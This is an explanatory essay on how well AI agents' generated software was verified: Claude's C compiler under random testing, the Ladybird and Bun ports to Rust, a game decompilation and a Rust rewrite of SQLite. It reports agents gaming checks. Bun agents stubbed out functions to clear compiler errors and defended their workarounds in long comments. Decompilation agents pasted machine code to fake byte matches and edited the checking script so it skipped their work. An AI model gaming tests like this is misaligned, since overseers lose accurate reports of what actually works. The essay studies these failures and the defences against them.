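Chris Lattner, who started both LLVM and Clang, thought the compiler was a milestone and compared it to the early work of a strong undergraduate team. But in *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026) also thought several design choices were aimed at passing tests rather than handling C in general. The clearest example involves system headers, which describe an operating system's library functions to the compiler and are messier than ordinary code. According to Lattner, the compiler appears not to read these files and instead has the definitions its tests need written into it. He therefore predicted that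 it would not generalise well beyond its test suite.

### Random programs with known answers

John Regehr, a computer scientist at the University of Utah, tested something close to that prediction. His research group built Csmith and YARPGen, which generate random C programs for testing compilers. Someone had already tried both on Claude's compiler and reported on GitHub that it miscompiled 14 of 101 programs from Csmith and 5 of 101 from YARPGen. A compiler miscompiles a valid program when it accepts it without an error but produces instructions that don't do what the program specifies. Regehr (2026) wanted to know how wrong the compiler was, and started with YARPGen.

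*Random Testing for C and C++ Compilers with YARPGen* (Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr, 2020) describes how the tool works out what each random program should output. YARPGen gives every variable a starting value, then adds arithmetic and conditions one at a time, computing the result of each as it goes. It can follow the programs from top to bottom because they have no loops. Each program ends by combining the final values of its variables into one number, called a checksum, and printing it. Every correct compiler must produce a program that prints the same checksum.

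The C standard leaves the effect of some operations undefined, such as dividing by zero or adding two signed integers whose sum is too large for the type. A compiler may do anything with these operations, so an odd result from a program that contains one wouldn't prove the compiler faulty. YARPGen therefore checks each operation against the values it will receive and rewrites the unsafe ones, for instance by changing an addition that would overflow into a subtraction. Csmith generates a wider range of programs, with loops and more complicated data, but can't predict their output. It therefore depends on differential testing, which compares a program's output between compilers, or between optimised and unoptimised builds from the same compiler.

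When YARPGen found a miscompilation, the program was usually too large to show what had gone wrong, so Regehr shrank it with a tool called C-Vise. C-Vise removes or simplifies a piece of the program and checks whether the compiler still gets the smaller version wrong. If so, it keeps the change. Otherwise, it restores the piece and tries another. The result is typically a program of a few lines. Removing a piece usually changes the correct checksum, so the search needs a trusted compiler to supply a new one at each step.

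One of Regehr's reduced programs turned on this line:

```c
b = a / (long)3;
```

Here `a` is an unsigned 32-bit number with the value 3,357,492,005, and `(long)` makes the program divide in 64 bits. The answer should be 1,119,164,001, but the compiled program gave a different result. The same 32 bits represent −937,475,291 as a signed number, so a compiler has to track whether a number is signed whenever it converts it between 32 and 64 bits. One fault Regehr reported would explain this case. The compiler used a division shortcut that is valid only for signed 32-bit numbers, which stop at 2,147,483,647, and applied it to larger unsigned numbers too.

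### Eleven repairs

Regehr found 11 faults this way. Ten involved the width or sign of an integer, and four of those were in optimisations that replace 64-bit operations with 32-bit ones. The remaining fault was in an optimisation that merges a comparison with the jump that depends on it. The compiler merged them even when the program had loaded an unrelated value in between, so the jump could go the wrong way. Regehr thought most of the faults were mistakes somebody would make by writing a C compiler without reading the standard carefully.

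OpenAI's coding agent Codex made the repairs. Regehr, who doesn't program in Rust, gave it each reduced program and access to GCC and LLVM, and asked it to fix the fault and add a regression test. The repairs worked, although he had half expected clumsy patches that would make the compiler worse. Codex went badly wrong only once, when the reduced program contained undefined behaviour and so had no correct result; Regehr noticed and threw that work away. He didn't try to judge whether the successful repairs were good code.

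After the eleventh repair, Regehr left YARPGen running overnight, and about 200,000 new programs produced no miscompilation. A night of Csmith, with about the same number of programs, also produced none. By the rule of three, 200,000 tests without a failure put the failure rate below about 1 in 67,000, with 95% confidence, for the kind of program that the generator produces. The Csmith result is more impressive because Regehr had used only YARPGen's programs to guide the repairs, and about one in seven Csmith programs had failed before the repairs.

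A handful of general mistakes explained a large number of the failures, which counts against the strongest reading of Lattner's prediction. Regehr pointed out that agents working only towards a fixed set of tests could easily have built a compiler so specialised that no short list of repairs would make it handle C in general. The finding doesn't settle the question of the system headers, since random arithmetic makes little use of them.

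Later that month, Regehr (2026), in *Zero-Degree-of-Freedom LLM Coding using Executable Oracles*, reported 34 miscompilation faults without explaining the difference from 11. He argued that the compiler wouldn't have had these faults if the agents had tested it with Csmith and YARPGen while building it. That seems likely, given how easily Codex repaired the faults once it had examples. But an independent check would then require a different generator.

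### The same test on established compilers

Compilers written by people fail random tests too. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) ran Csmith against 11 of them over three years, including GCC, LLVM and five commercial products, and reported more than 325 new faults. Every compiler crashed on some valid programs and silently miscompiled others. Several were in routine use for safety-critical devices. GCC's developers marked 25 of the faults as serious enough to block a release.

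Yang and colleagues concluded that fixed test suites, the main way of testing compilers, were inadequate for quality control. They thought Csmith's advantage was that it combines language features in ways people rarely think to write. Line coverage, the usual measure of a test suite, doesn't capture this. Adding 10,000 random programs to GCC's own suite raised its line coverage only from 75.1% to 75.6%. The random programs mostly ran lines that the suite already ran, but in new combinations and with new values.

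They also measured how often various releases miscompiled a million random programs, each tried at five optimisation levels. No version of GCC exceeded 0.05%. LLVM ranged from 7.5% in its worst version to 0.0002% in its newest. Claude's compiler failed on 14 of 101 programs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8% to 22%. The test settings differed, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that Claude's compiler miscompiled programs hundreds of times as often as any GCC release in the study and somewhat more often than the worst LLVM version.

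The kinds of fault found in GCC and in Claude's compiler overlapped more than Regehr's comments suggest. He didn't think his group had ever found faults in GCC like the ones in Claude's compiler. But the first example in the 2011 paper is a version of GCC that treated 1 as greater than 255 when one number was signed and the other unsigned. That version shipped with Ubuntu, whose developers had modified it heavily, and the standard GCC release didn't have the fault.

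Differential testing works unusually well for compilers. Knight and Leveson's students often made the same mistakes, but Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output for a Csmith program. They suggested this is because compilers represent programs internally in very different ways. Claude's compiler may be less independent of GCC and LLVM. Lattner believes Claude effectively translated large parts of them into Rust, so the compiler could share faults with them that only an independent answer, such as YARPGen's, would reveal.

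#### A compiler with a proved core

One compiler did much better than the rest. CompCert has a computer-checked proof that its core preserves the meaning of the programs it translates. Yang and colleagues still found six faults that made it produce wrong code without warning, all in a part that the proof didn't cover. One concerned this expression:

```c
-1 <= (1 && x)
```

The part in brackets is always 0 or 1, so the comparison is always true. CompCert's PowerPC version made it false, apparently because it treated −1 as a huge unsigned number, much like the faults in Claude's compiler. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to cover such conversions. Two more faults arose because CompCert's formal description of the processor left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. The proof was valid for the processor as described, but the assembler for the real one rejected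 the oversized numbers, so neither fault silently produced a wrong program.

By early 2011, Yang and colleagues had spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert, and its development version was the only compiler in which they couldn't find a wrong-code fault. They found none of the optimiser faults that were common in the others.

A coding agent has since written a similar compiler, Axon, which Rinard (2026) tested in *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent*. Axon has proofs for its core translation steps, but during development it had been tried only on a small set of benchmark programs. Most random inputs exposed either a defect or a rejected optimisation. The rejections didn't affect correctness, because each optimisation has to supply a certificate that it hasn't changed what the program does, and the compiler skips the optimisation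 if a proved checker refuses the certificate. As with Claude's compiler, after a modest number of automatic repairs, new random inputs exposed no more problems. Rinard concluded that the agent had left isolated faults but had not fitted the whole compiler to its benchmarks.

#### When a generator runs out of faults

Claude's compiler may still have faults despite Regehr's two clean nights. Livinskii and colleagues explain that a generator eventually stops finding faults because its programs can't exercise some parts of the compiler. Csmith had nearly stopped finding faults in GCC and LLVM when YARPGen found more than 220 in those two and Intel's compiler. *Semantic Reification* (Chopra, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported 59 more in GCC and LLVM, 36 of which made the compiler produce wrong code. Earlier generators, which avoid loops whose number of repetitions is hard to predict, couldn't have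 found 50 of the 59. One had been in GCC for nearly eight years.

The untested area is larger for Claude's compiler. The 2011 version of Csmith did not generate floating-point numbers, strings, recursion or function pointers, and neither generator was designed to check whether a compiler rejects invalid programs. Regehr expected more faults outside the generators' scope.

### What the 99% predicted

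The high pass rate reflected real ability. The compiler handled most of the language, including obscure features, and random programs stopped exposing faults after only a few repairs. But a good score on the test suites was not enough to predict success with large programs. The compiler produced by Claude Opus 4.5, the previous model Carlini tried, could also pass large test suites, but it couldn't build any large real project. Opus 4.6's compiler could build several, and the best evidence for this is the builds themselves, which Carlini had added to the tests.

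The 99% pass rate also didn't measure how often the compiler would silently get a new program wrong. At a 1% failure rate per program, about one of the 101 Csmith programs would have failed, but 14 did. Part of the difference may be due to program size, since test suites contain many small programs that each check one or two things, while a random program combines many operations. If a program depends on 15 things and each has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the program has a 14% chance of failing (1 − 0.99¹⁵). A pass rate measured on small tests therefore overstates how reliable a compiler will be on large programs.

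The agents had also spent two weeks changing the compiler until it passed those tests, and nobody had done that for the random programs. More time with the same tests might not have helped. In *SpecBench*, the gap between scores on visible and hidden tests persisted as agents kept working, and the largest gaps often grew.

A pass rate this high is also too common to tell compilers apart. GCC passes nearly all of its own tests too, yet random testing has been finding faults in it for more than 15 years. RISE, an open-source project, now runs Csmith and YARPGen against GCC continuously and finds faults that GCC's own suite misses. GCC and Claude's compiler would have looked almost equally good on the torture suite, but on random programs GCC miscompiled fewer than 1 in 2,000 and Claude's compiler about 1 in 7.

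## Ladybird and Bun: ports checked against the old program

Porting a program means rewriting it in another language, or for another kind of machine, without changing what it does. The old program can therefore serve as the reference implementation, as GCC can for a new C compiler. Most programs have no existing counterpart that should behave in exactly the same way. Developers don't have to write a specification for a port, because they can run the old program to see what the new one should do. In 2026 two projects, the web browser Ladybird and the JavaScript runtime Bun, used AI agents to port large amounts of working code to Rust.

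### Ladybird's identical bytecode

Ladybird is an open-source browser whose developers are writing their own engine, mostly in C++. They wanted a language that prevents memory errors, tried Apple's Swift without much success, and settled on Rust. In *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI*, Andreas Kling (2026) describes the first step, a port of the front half of LibJS, the browser's JavaScript engine.

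LibJS splits a script into words and symbols, arranges them in a tree that reflects the script's structure, and translates the tree into bytecode, a list of simple instructions that the rest of the engine carries out. Kling, who founded the project, ported these stages to Rust and left the rest in C++. He used Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex but directed them closely with hundreds of small prompts, and he decided what to port next and what the Rust should look like. Afterwards he had different models search the result for mistakes. The port came to about 25,000 lines and took about two weeks. Kling thinks it would have taken him several months by hand.

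From the start, he required the Rust version to produce exactly the same bytes as the C++ version. This is much stricter than requiring the same test results. Suppose a script adds 2 and 3, and a test checks that the answer is 5. Two translators could choose different instructions and both pass, but a comparison of the bytecode would reveal the difference. The same C++ code executes both versions' bytecode, so if the bytecode is identical, the script should behave identically.

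Any script can serve as a test in this comparison. Kling browsed the web with both versions running in lockstep and checked that they produced the same output for all the JavaScript on the pages he visited.

Ladybird (2026) reported in its February newsletter that the Rust and C++ versions produced identical bytecode, with zero regressions, across 52,898 tests from test262, the conformance suite for the JavaScript standard, and 12,461 of the project's own tests. Kling's table of results counts regressions rather than passes, so Ladybird may still fail some of these tests. If the C++ version misread some rare construction and failed a test, the Rust version had to produce the same wrong bytecode and fail the same test, which would not count as a regression. Kling says that his top priority was compatibility with the C++ version, with correctness "a close second".

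The same newsletter describes a fault that such a port could have copied. Tumblr's feed began to load in February after the developers corrected how LibJS scoped certain function declarations. Judging by the two pull request numbers, they made that correction shortly before the port. If the port had come first, a faithful translation would probably have kept the feed broken in both versions, and comparing them would not have revealed the fault.

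Neither test suite is a random sample of the scripts a browser runs. The lockstep browsing comes closer, but Kling doesn't say how many scripts it covered. Anyone can extend it, though, because one setting runs both the Rust and C++ versions and compares them. The Rust version is now the default on all platforms, and another setting switches back to C++.

Requiring identical bytecode made the Rust code harder to read. It imitates details of the C++ code, such as how it assigns temporary values to registers, only so that the bytecode will match. Kling expects to simplify it once the developers are comfortable retiring the C++ version. Any simplification that changes the bytecode will end the exact comparison, so later changes will depend on ordinary tests.

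### The Bun port

Like the older and more widely used Node.js, Bun runs JavaScript outside a browser. It also installs packages, bundles code for release and runs tests. It has more than 22 million downloads a month, and Anthropic's Claude Code runs on it. The main account of the port is *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, by Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner (2026). Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and made the model that did the work, a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. He is nonetheless unusually frank about what went wrong.

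The old version was in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory themselves. Bun kept crashing and leaking memory because its code used memory after releasing it, released it twice or forgot to release it. Safe Rust rules out the first two mistakes and makes the third much less likely. But Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, and Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code would need a year to translate it. Up to 64 agents did it in 11 days, for about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

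#### The guide and the reviewers

Before any agent wrote Rust, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how patterns in the Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude wrote up the result as a porting guide. The guide was 600 lines long, according to Gergely Orosz in *The Pulse*, who quotes some of its rules. Agents could not use Rust's own system for asynchronous functions, because the Zig version used callbacks, and they had to leave a note wherever Rust's ownership rules forced them to rearrange the code. Agents also worked out how long the memory for every field of every data structure had to remain valid, which Rust's compiler checks and Zig's doesn't. Sumner read over both the porting guide and the write-up of this memory analysis.

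He then tried the process on 3 of the 1,448 files. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust, two others compared it with the Zig original and the guide, and a fourth applied their corrections. The reviewers worked in separate sessions and their only job was to find faults, because Sumner thought an agent that had written code would be inclined to get it accepted. But the writer and reviewers were all Claude, so a reviewer could easily share the writer's misreading.

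When Sumner extended this to all the files, the agents immediately began undoing each other's work with Git, the tool that records changes to the code. He banned the commands responsible and started again. At its fastest, the system produced about 1,300 lines a minute, and two agents reviewed each line, but none of the code worked at this stage.

#### Compiler errors as a task list

The new code had about 16,000 compiler errors, or 250 for each of the 64 agents. Sumner had a script run the compiler on one part of the program at a time, group the errors by file and hand them out as tasks. Two reviewers again checked the changes.

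Sumner had asked for all the parts to compile, and some agents achieved this by replacing functions that had errors with stubs. A stub has the right name and types but does none of the work, so this shortened the list of errors without bringing the program any closer to working. The agents also began adding long comments defending their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and he reports that the problem stopped within a few hours.

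#### The test suite

Bun's tests are in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript that Bun can run directly. They contain no Zig, so nobody had to translate them, and the same files could check both versions. In the first full run on Bun's build servers, 972 test files failed. Two days later 23 still failed, and after another day and a half, everything passed on Linux. Sumner merged the port on 14 May, once the whole suite passed on every platform, with no tests deleted or skipped:

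| Platform | Tests | Assertions |
|---|---|---|
| Debian 13 | 60,624 | 1,386,826 |
| macOS 14 | 58,850 | 1,259,953 |
| Windows 2019 | 57,337 | 1,007,544 |

An assertion is a single check within a test, so the Debian tests averaged about 23 checks each. Before merging, Sumner also confirmed by hand that the tests were really running. This was sensible because Bun's test runner is part of Bun, so the agents had just ported the program that would report whether their work passed.

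After the merge, the team ran 11 rounds of security review using another Anthropic product and set up continuous fuzzing of every parser in Bun. By July the fuzzer had run the parsers 100 billion times, which led to about 15 fixes. Agents wrote the fixes and people reviewed them.

#### How much a person read

Sumner watched the agents' output for most of the 11 days. He checked that the reviewers were catching real differences from the Zig code, and he read a lot of the Rust alongside the original. He doesn't claim to have read all of it. The pull request added more than a million lines, and by July Bun had about 780,000 lines of Rust. One person reading 500 lines an hour, which is fast for careful work, would need about nine months to read those 780,000 lines.

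Most of what the team knew about the program may still hold after the port. The Rust follows the Zig function by function, and Sumner writes that anyone who understands the old code will understand the new. In Naur's terms, the team's theory of the program still applies, which wouldn't be true if agents had designed a new Bun from a description. Orosz thinks repeating the exercise takes an engineer who knows the codebase very well and an extremely robust test suite.

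Sumner describes no equivalent of Kling's lockstep runs. Reviewing agents compared the new source code with the old, and the tests people had written for Bun over the years checked its behaviour. Where no test existed, a change in behaviour could be caught only if a reviewing agent noticed a difference between the old and new source code.

### A side effect that disappeared

By 8 July the team knew of 19 regressions from the port and had fixed all of them. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but does something different. One involved a line in Bun's development server, which updates a web page in the browser whenever the programmer edits a file. To do so, it keeps a graph of the project's files. Here is the ported line, simplified, with a safe version below it:

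```rust
// As ported
debug_assert!(graph.insert_stale(file)? == expected_index);

// Safe version
let index = graph.insert_stale(file)?;
debug_assert!(index == expected_index);
```

The line adds a file to the graph, then checks that the file ended up in the expected position. In Zig, `assert` is an ordinary function, so the program always evaluates what is inside the brackets, including the call that adds the file. Rust's `debug_assert!` is a macro that takes effect only in debug builds, which programmers use during development. The compiler removes the whole line from release builds, which users download. The released program therefore never added the file, and live updates failed in some projects that use the interface library React.

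The compiler couldn't catch this fault, because both forms compile. A reviewer who compared the Rust with the Zig would have seen nearly the same line twice. Debug builds worked, so the test suite could find the fault only by updating the right sort of React project in a release build. Sumner mentions tests that timed out in debug builds, so the agents ran at least some of the suite on those. He doesn't say which build the final runs used, but since every test passed, no test in those runs can have exercised this case in a release build.

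More tests of the same kind would have been a slow way to find such faults. Once somebody knows that the two languages differ here, it is easier to search the code for every `debug_assert!` that contains a function call. Clippy, the standard tool for finding suspicious Rust code, has an optional rule that flags many of them.

### A placeholder of 64

Another regression came from a placeholder value that nobody replaced. When Bun looks for the files that a project imports, it stores long filenames in a main list and adds overflow blocks when that list is full. The Zig code gave each block room for 2,048 names, a quarter of the size of the main list. In the port, an agent set the block size to 64 and noted in a comment that this was a stand-in until the real value was supplied in a later phase of the work.

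Sumner gives the resulting limits as 8.4 million filenames before the port and 270,272 after it. The numbers fit a main list of 8,192 names and 4,095 overflow blocks:

8,192 + 4,095 × 2,048 = 8,394,752

8,192 + 4,095 × 64 = 270,272

Some real projects exceeded the lower limit, and Bun crashed. The test suite missed this because both versions behave identically until a single process has stored 270,272 long filenames. The suite includes stress tests, some of which start about 10,000 processes, but evidently none that stores so many filenames in one process. The old limit of 8.4 million had probably never caused a problem, so nobody had a reason to write a test for it. Running the two versions side by side wouldn't have revealed the fault either, unless somebody had tried a very large project.

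The reviewers had a better chance of catching the placeholder, because the value 64 plainly differed from the Zig code and the comment next to it marked the work as unfinished. But the comment may also have given them a reason to accept the difference. Like the stubs, the placeholder let the code compile with part of the job undone, but it was harder to notice because the program worked for nearly everyone.

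### Old faults in new code

The lower limit also exposed an older mistake. If there is room for 4,095 blocks, numbered from 0, the last one is number 4,094. The Zig code also allowed number 4,095, and the agents copied this. In the old version, a project would have needed more than 8 million filenames to trigger the fault. The team compiled the old program for macOS and Linux without bounds checks, so there it would have written past the end of the list into other memory. Rust keeps those checks, so the new program stopped with an error.

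A faithful port should be expected to do this. The agents were told to match the Zig, and a reviewer who compared the two would have found that they agreed. A test that compared the two programs' output would also have passed as long as it stayed below the limit.

Sometimes the old behaviour is right because people rely on it, as with Excel's date numbers. Another of Bun's regressions involved text in a format that uses two bytes for most characters. If a file ended in half a character, the old program ignored the extra byte, but the new one crashed because a Rust library function accepts only an even number of bytes. The team made Bun ignore the byte again, treating the old behaviour as correct whether or not anyone had chosen it deliberately.

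A port would settle the shop's $100 question the same way, by copying whatever the old program does. That is a reasonable default, because the shop apparently hasn't objected. But the old program's behavior is weaker evidence of what the shop wants than the manager's answer, since perhaps nobody has ever placed an order for exactly $100.

A port can also fail a comparison because it improves on the old program. One Bun test parses a file with 25,000 levels of nesting, written in the configuration format TOML, and requires an error instead of a crash. The Zig version ran out of stack space, the memory that tracks nested function calls, and reported an error. The Rust version uses less of this memory, so it read the file successfully and failed the test. Whoever wrote the test presumably wanted Bun not to crash, but the test also required Bun to keep a limitation of the old program.

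By July, Bun's Rust version had fixed 128 bugs that the team could reproduce in the last Zig version, partly because Rust releases memory automatically when a value goes out of use. Prisma, a database company that runs its customers' code on Bun, tested both versions and found that the Rust version no longer had a memory leak and a deadlock in the database connections. Bun's port was deliberately less exact than Ladybird's because the team wanted to keep the old behaviour except where it was a memory error. No automatic comparison of the two versions can determine which differences are corrected memory errors.

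### What users have reported since

Claude Code switched to the Rust version on 17 June, and Sumner wrote three weeks later that barely anyone had noticed. But Claude Code is only one program, and it uses only part of Bun. Bun 1.4, the first stable release for everyone, came out on 20 August.

Two weeks later, *Bun v1.4.1* (Sumner, 2026) listed fixes for 202 issues and labelled at least 15 of the faults as regressions in 1.4.0. For example, network requests with a time limit of four seconds or less gave up too early, and some internet address lookups failed on a Mac connected to a VPN. A streamed download could also lose its end if the server closed the connection during an upload. These faults affected ordinary uses of the program, and a test suite with 1.39 million assertions had not caught them.

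Adding these 15 to the 19 porting mistakes would be wrong, because the notes don't say what caused each one and the port was only one of many changes in 1.4. Sumner and colleagues (2026), in *Bun 1.4*, describe a release with over 2,900 fixes, several new features and rewritten modules for two versions of the web protocol HTTP. The timing of a fix can also be misleading about the cause of the fault. Dylan Conway (2026), in *Bun v1.4.2*, fixed two regressions a day after 1.4.1 came out, and 1.4.1 itself had introduced one of them. Nobody outside the team can tell from these notes how many faults the port caused, so 19 is best read as a minimum.

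The standard of comparison had also begun to change. Bun aims to be a drop-in replacement for Node.js, and version 1.4 added 1,517 tests from Node's own suite to the ones that must pass on every change. Where the old Bun and Node differ, making the new Bun match Node means it no longer matches the old Bun. エンジニアノート's *【JS・フロントエンド】Bun 1.3→1.4 移行ログ* (2026), a Japanese developer's log of moving two small tools to the new version, describes four things that broke, each confirmed by running it on both versions. These included a function missing from the web server module, reads from a paused data stream that returned one chunk instead of everything waiting, and a loosely written configuration file that Bun used to accept but now rejected. The developer thought all four needed only small edits to the tools, and pointed readers to Bun's own list of incompatible changes. These are regressions relative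 to the old Bun, but the team may well have intended some of them.

Later reports are mostly good. In *The Bun runtime, now even bunnier*, Allam (2026) announced in October that Trigger.dev, which runs background tasks for other companies, had removed Node.js from its Bun containers and now ran its own code there on Bun 1.4.4. That version included fixes from Bun's October security advisories. The two problems Allam names involve a decompression library and the list of trusted certificates, and neither sounds like a porting mistake. The Bun team has also continued to port software. *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) introduced a type checker ported from Microsoft's, which passes all of TypeScript's conformance tests.

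In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Tero Piirainen, a critic of the project, was more worried about how the team now works. Sumner had first promised the release for 7 July. In the month before Piirainen wrote, a bot made 15,800 commits to Bun's code and Sumner made 790, and more than 5,000 pull requests were waiting. None of this shows that the code is bad, but the claim that the team still understands the program rests on its similarity to the Zig version, and it becomes less similar as agents change the code.

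### A game that ran and was wrong

Both ports had a fixed standard for "correct" before the agents started, but Maurice Heumann's project did not. His *500+ Billion Tokens Later* (2026) describes three months of using agents to decompile a first-person shooter, which Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens to rebuild* identifies as *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2* from 2009. Decompiling means reconstructing readable source code from the machine code that a company ships. Like a port, it starts from a working program that developers can check to settle any question about behaviour.

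In the first month, three agents reconstructed functions while a fourth reviewed their work, and they got through about 80% of the game. The game started, showed its menu and loaded maps, and the code was very readable, so Heumann and his collaborators believed the work was good. Then they found that much of it was wrong. The agents had used the wrong types, laid out data incorrectly, invented some logic and removed other logic. For example, the original game reads its settings directly from memory, but the agents had replaced this with table lookups that took far longer.

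Heumann blames the lack of an objective standard. The team had asked for an accurate reconstruction, but also for bug fixes, better security and code that would run on other systems. When the reviewing agent found a difference from the original, it couldn't tell a mistake from an intended improvement. If the agent that wrote the code had justified the difference in a comment, the reviewer also tended to accept the explanation instead of checking the original game. Bun's porting guide and Sumner's rule about long comments dealt with these two problems.

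The team postponed the improvements and added an automatic check. According to CodeReport Global's *AI Agent Code Verification Fails?* (2026), the check compiled each reconstructed function with the original tools and compared the resulting bytes with the game's. Some bytes are addresses that depend on where other parts of the program are placed, so for those the check confirmed only that they referred to the same thing. Some agents then tried to cheat by pasting machine instructions into the C++ code, which produces the right bytes without reconstructing anything. Others edited the checking script so that it would skip their functions. The team moved the check to a separate build system and made it detect changes to the script.

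Tom's Hardware reported that by October the reconstruction contained 99% of the game's functions, and 83% matched the original byte for byte. The functions that didn't match aren't necessarily wrong, because a compiler can translate two equivalent pieces of source code into slightly different instructions.

For the functions that match, the evidence is stronger than anything in the two ports. Two functions with the same instructions and data do the same thing for every possible input, so nobody has to choose test cases. Ladybird's comparison was also exact, but it covered only the two programs' output on the scripts that somebody ran. Bun's suite checked even less, because it covered only the results written into its tests.

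Neither port could have used Heumann's check, since Rust code compiles to different instructions from C++ or Zig even when it does the same job. Bun could probably have used Ladybird's check for some of its parts. Its bundler, for example, turns a project into output files, and the team could have run both versions on thousands of public packages and compared the files. That might have found some of the bundling regressions that users later reported. The same comparison would have been much harder for a development server or a network connection, where the result depends on timing and on what the other side does.

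Code can match the original byte for byte and still fall short of what people doing this work want. In *Using Coding Agents to Decompile Nintendo 64 Games*, Lewis counts a function as finished only when it matches the original exactly. But he also wants code that a programmer of that era could plausibly have written, with simple control flow and sensible data structures, because later functions can then reuse it. An agent can reach a perfect match with strange code that exists only to trigger a compiler quirk, and Lewis has to read the code to find out whether it did.

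## A Rust rewrite of SQLite: passing tests and failing on speed

A rewritten program can return the right answer every time and still be too slow to use. SQLite is a database that runs inside other programs, including web browsers and many phone apps. In March 2026 the blog KatanaQuant published an analysis of an AI-generated Rust rewrite of SQLite, about 576,000 lines long. The rewrite compiled and passed its own tests. The analysis timed lookups by primary key, the column that identifies each row, in a table of only 100 rows. SQLite took 0.09 milliseconds and the rewrite took 1,815.43 milliseconds, about 20,171 times as long.

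Both programs found the right rows, so a comparison of their outputs, like the one Ladybird's developers made, would have reported no difference.

The rewrite appears to be FrankenSQLite, which its developers describe as a SQLite-compatible database engine written from scratch. Its *fsqlite* package, the one applications use, has since reached version 0.4.4, so the March timings are from an earlier version.

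### A lookup that read every row

A database can find customer 73 among a million without reading every row by using an index, a sorted structure that leads quickly to the right row. It creates an index for the primary key automatically, as Winand explains in *Primary Keys*. When the key is a whole number, SQLite doesn't need a separate index, because it stores the table in order of the key.

The query planner is the part of a database that decides how to find the rows a query asks for. The rewrite had code for the fast search, and it kept a flag, `is_ipk`, that marked a column as a whole-number primary key. But the planner never checked the flag. It chose the fast search only when a query used one of SQLite's built-in names for the key, such as `rowid`. Programmers usually give the column a name of their own:

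```sql
SELECT name FROM users WHERE id = 73;
```

The rewrite read the whole table for a query like this. Each half of the job worked on its own, and a test that used the name `rowid` would have run the fast search and counted towards coverage.

A typical small test can't detect this fault. A short example in FrankenSQLite's documentation creates such a table, inserts Alice as user 1, looks up user 1 by `id` and checks that the name is Alice. The check passes whether the lookup searches the index or reads the whole table, and since the table has one row, reading all of it takes no more work than searching the index.

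The analysis also found that the rewrite called `fsync` after every statement that changed data outside a larger transaction. Operating systems keep newly written data in memory for a while, and `fsync` makes a program wait until the data is safely on the disk. SQLite waits too, but on Linux it is usually built to call `fdatasync`, which can skip some of the file system's bookkeeping. *Using Postgres pg_test_fsync tool for testing low latency writes* reports that, on the disk tested, a pair of small writes took 5.6 milliseconds with `fsync` and 1.3 with `fdatasync`. At those speeds, a program making 100 separate insertions would wait 0.56 seconds instead of 0.13.

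Several smaller inefficiencies affected reads as well. The rewrite copied and retranslated a query each time the query ran, even if it had kept the parsed version. It copied a whole page of data whenever it read one from memory, and it rebuilt its description of all the tables after each committed statement. A cautious programmer could defend each choice, since copying data is a simple way to avoid corrupting it, but together they slow down every statement.

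### How much of the 20,171 the missing index explains

A full scan of a table with *n* rows examines *n* rows. A search of a sorted structure can discard half of the remaining rows at each step, so it needs about log₂ *n* steps. The difference between them depends on the size of the table:

| Rows in the table | Rows read by a scan | Steps in an index search | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
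| 100 | 100 | 7 | 14 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 14 | 714 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 20 | 50,000 |

The 20,171-fold slowdown therefore applies only to a table of 100 rows. It would be different for any other table, and could be far worse for a large one.

At 100 rows, however, the missing index accounts for a factor of only about 14. This figure is rough, because the steps in a scan and in a search don't take exactly the same time, but it leaves a factor of about 1,400 to explain. Most of the slowness in the published test must have come from overhead like the copying and rebuilding. The planner's fault was still probably more serious for anybody with a large table, because the time a scan takes grows with the table, unlike the time needed to retranslate a query.

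One timing can't separate the two. Suppose that a lookup takes *a* milliseconds of fixed work plus *b* milliseconds for each row it reads:

T(*n*) = *a* + *b* · *n*

A measurement at a single table size gives one equation with two unknowns. The tester can solve for both by measuring at a second size.

### Timing at n, 2n, 4n and 8n

In practice, it is better to take four measurements, each on a table twice as large as the last, and look at how the time grows. The growth shows roughly what kind of work the program is doing. Starting from 100,000 rows, the times relative to the first measurement should be:

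| How the work grows | *n* | 2*n* | 4*n* | 8*n* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With log *n* (index search) | 1 | 1.06 | 1.12 | 1.18 |
| With *n* (full scan) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| With *n*² (comparing every row with every other) | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |

If the time grows as *n*ᵏ, then doubling *n* multiplies it by 2ᵏ, so the tester can calculate *k* as log₂ of the ratio between neighbouring measurements. A lookup by primary key should give a *k* close to 0. A value close to 1 means the database is reading the whole table.

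This is related to metamorphic testing because it checks a relation between several runs rather than the result of any single run. The tester needs to know roughly how the work should grow, but doesn't need a second database or a stated speed requirement. The results are much the same on a slow laptop as on a fast server.

A growth test on small tables can miss the same fault that the functional tests missed. For example, if a database needs 17.8 milliseconds of fixed work per lookup and 0.002 milliseconds per row (figures invented for illustration), lookups at 100, 200, 400 and 800 rows would take 18.0, 18.2, 18.6 and 19.4 milliseconds, which looks almost flat. At 100,000, 200,000, 400,000 and 800,000 rows, they would take about 218, 418, 818 and 1,618 milliseconds, nearly doubling each time.

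Some scans stop at the first match, so they finish immediately at every table size if the tester always asks for the first row. Looking up random rows avoids this. A sudden jump in one measurement may only mean that the table has outgrown the computer's memory and the database has started reading from disk.

A growth test would not reveal the other factor of 1,400. If a database does the right number of steps but takes 1,400 times too long over each, its times will still grow as they should. The slowdown shows up only in a comparison with another program, which is how the March analysis found it. SQLRite's *Benchmarks* describes a regular comparison between another small Rust database and SQLite on a fixed set of tasks. Some of the gaps reached a factor of several million, and the developers treated those as faults to repair.

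### What a speed comparison needs

A 20,171-fold gap is hard to produce by accident, so even a careless measurement would have revealed it. Most claims about speed concern differences of a few percent to a few times, and the measurement method matters much more for those.

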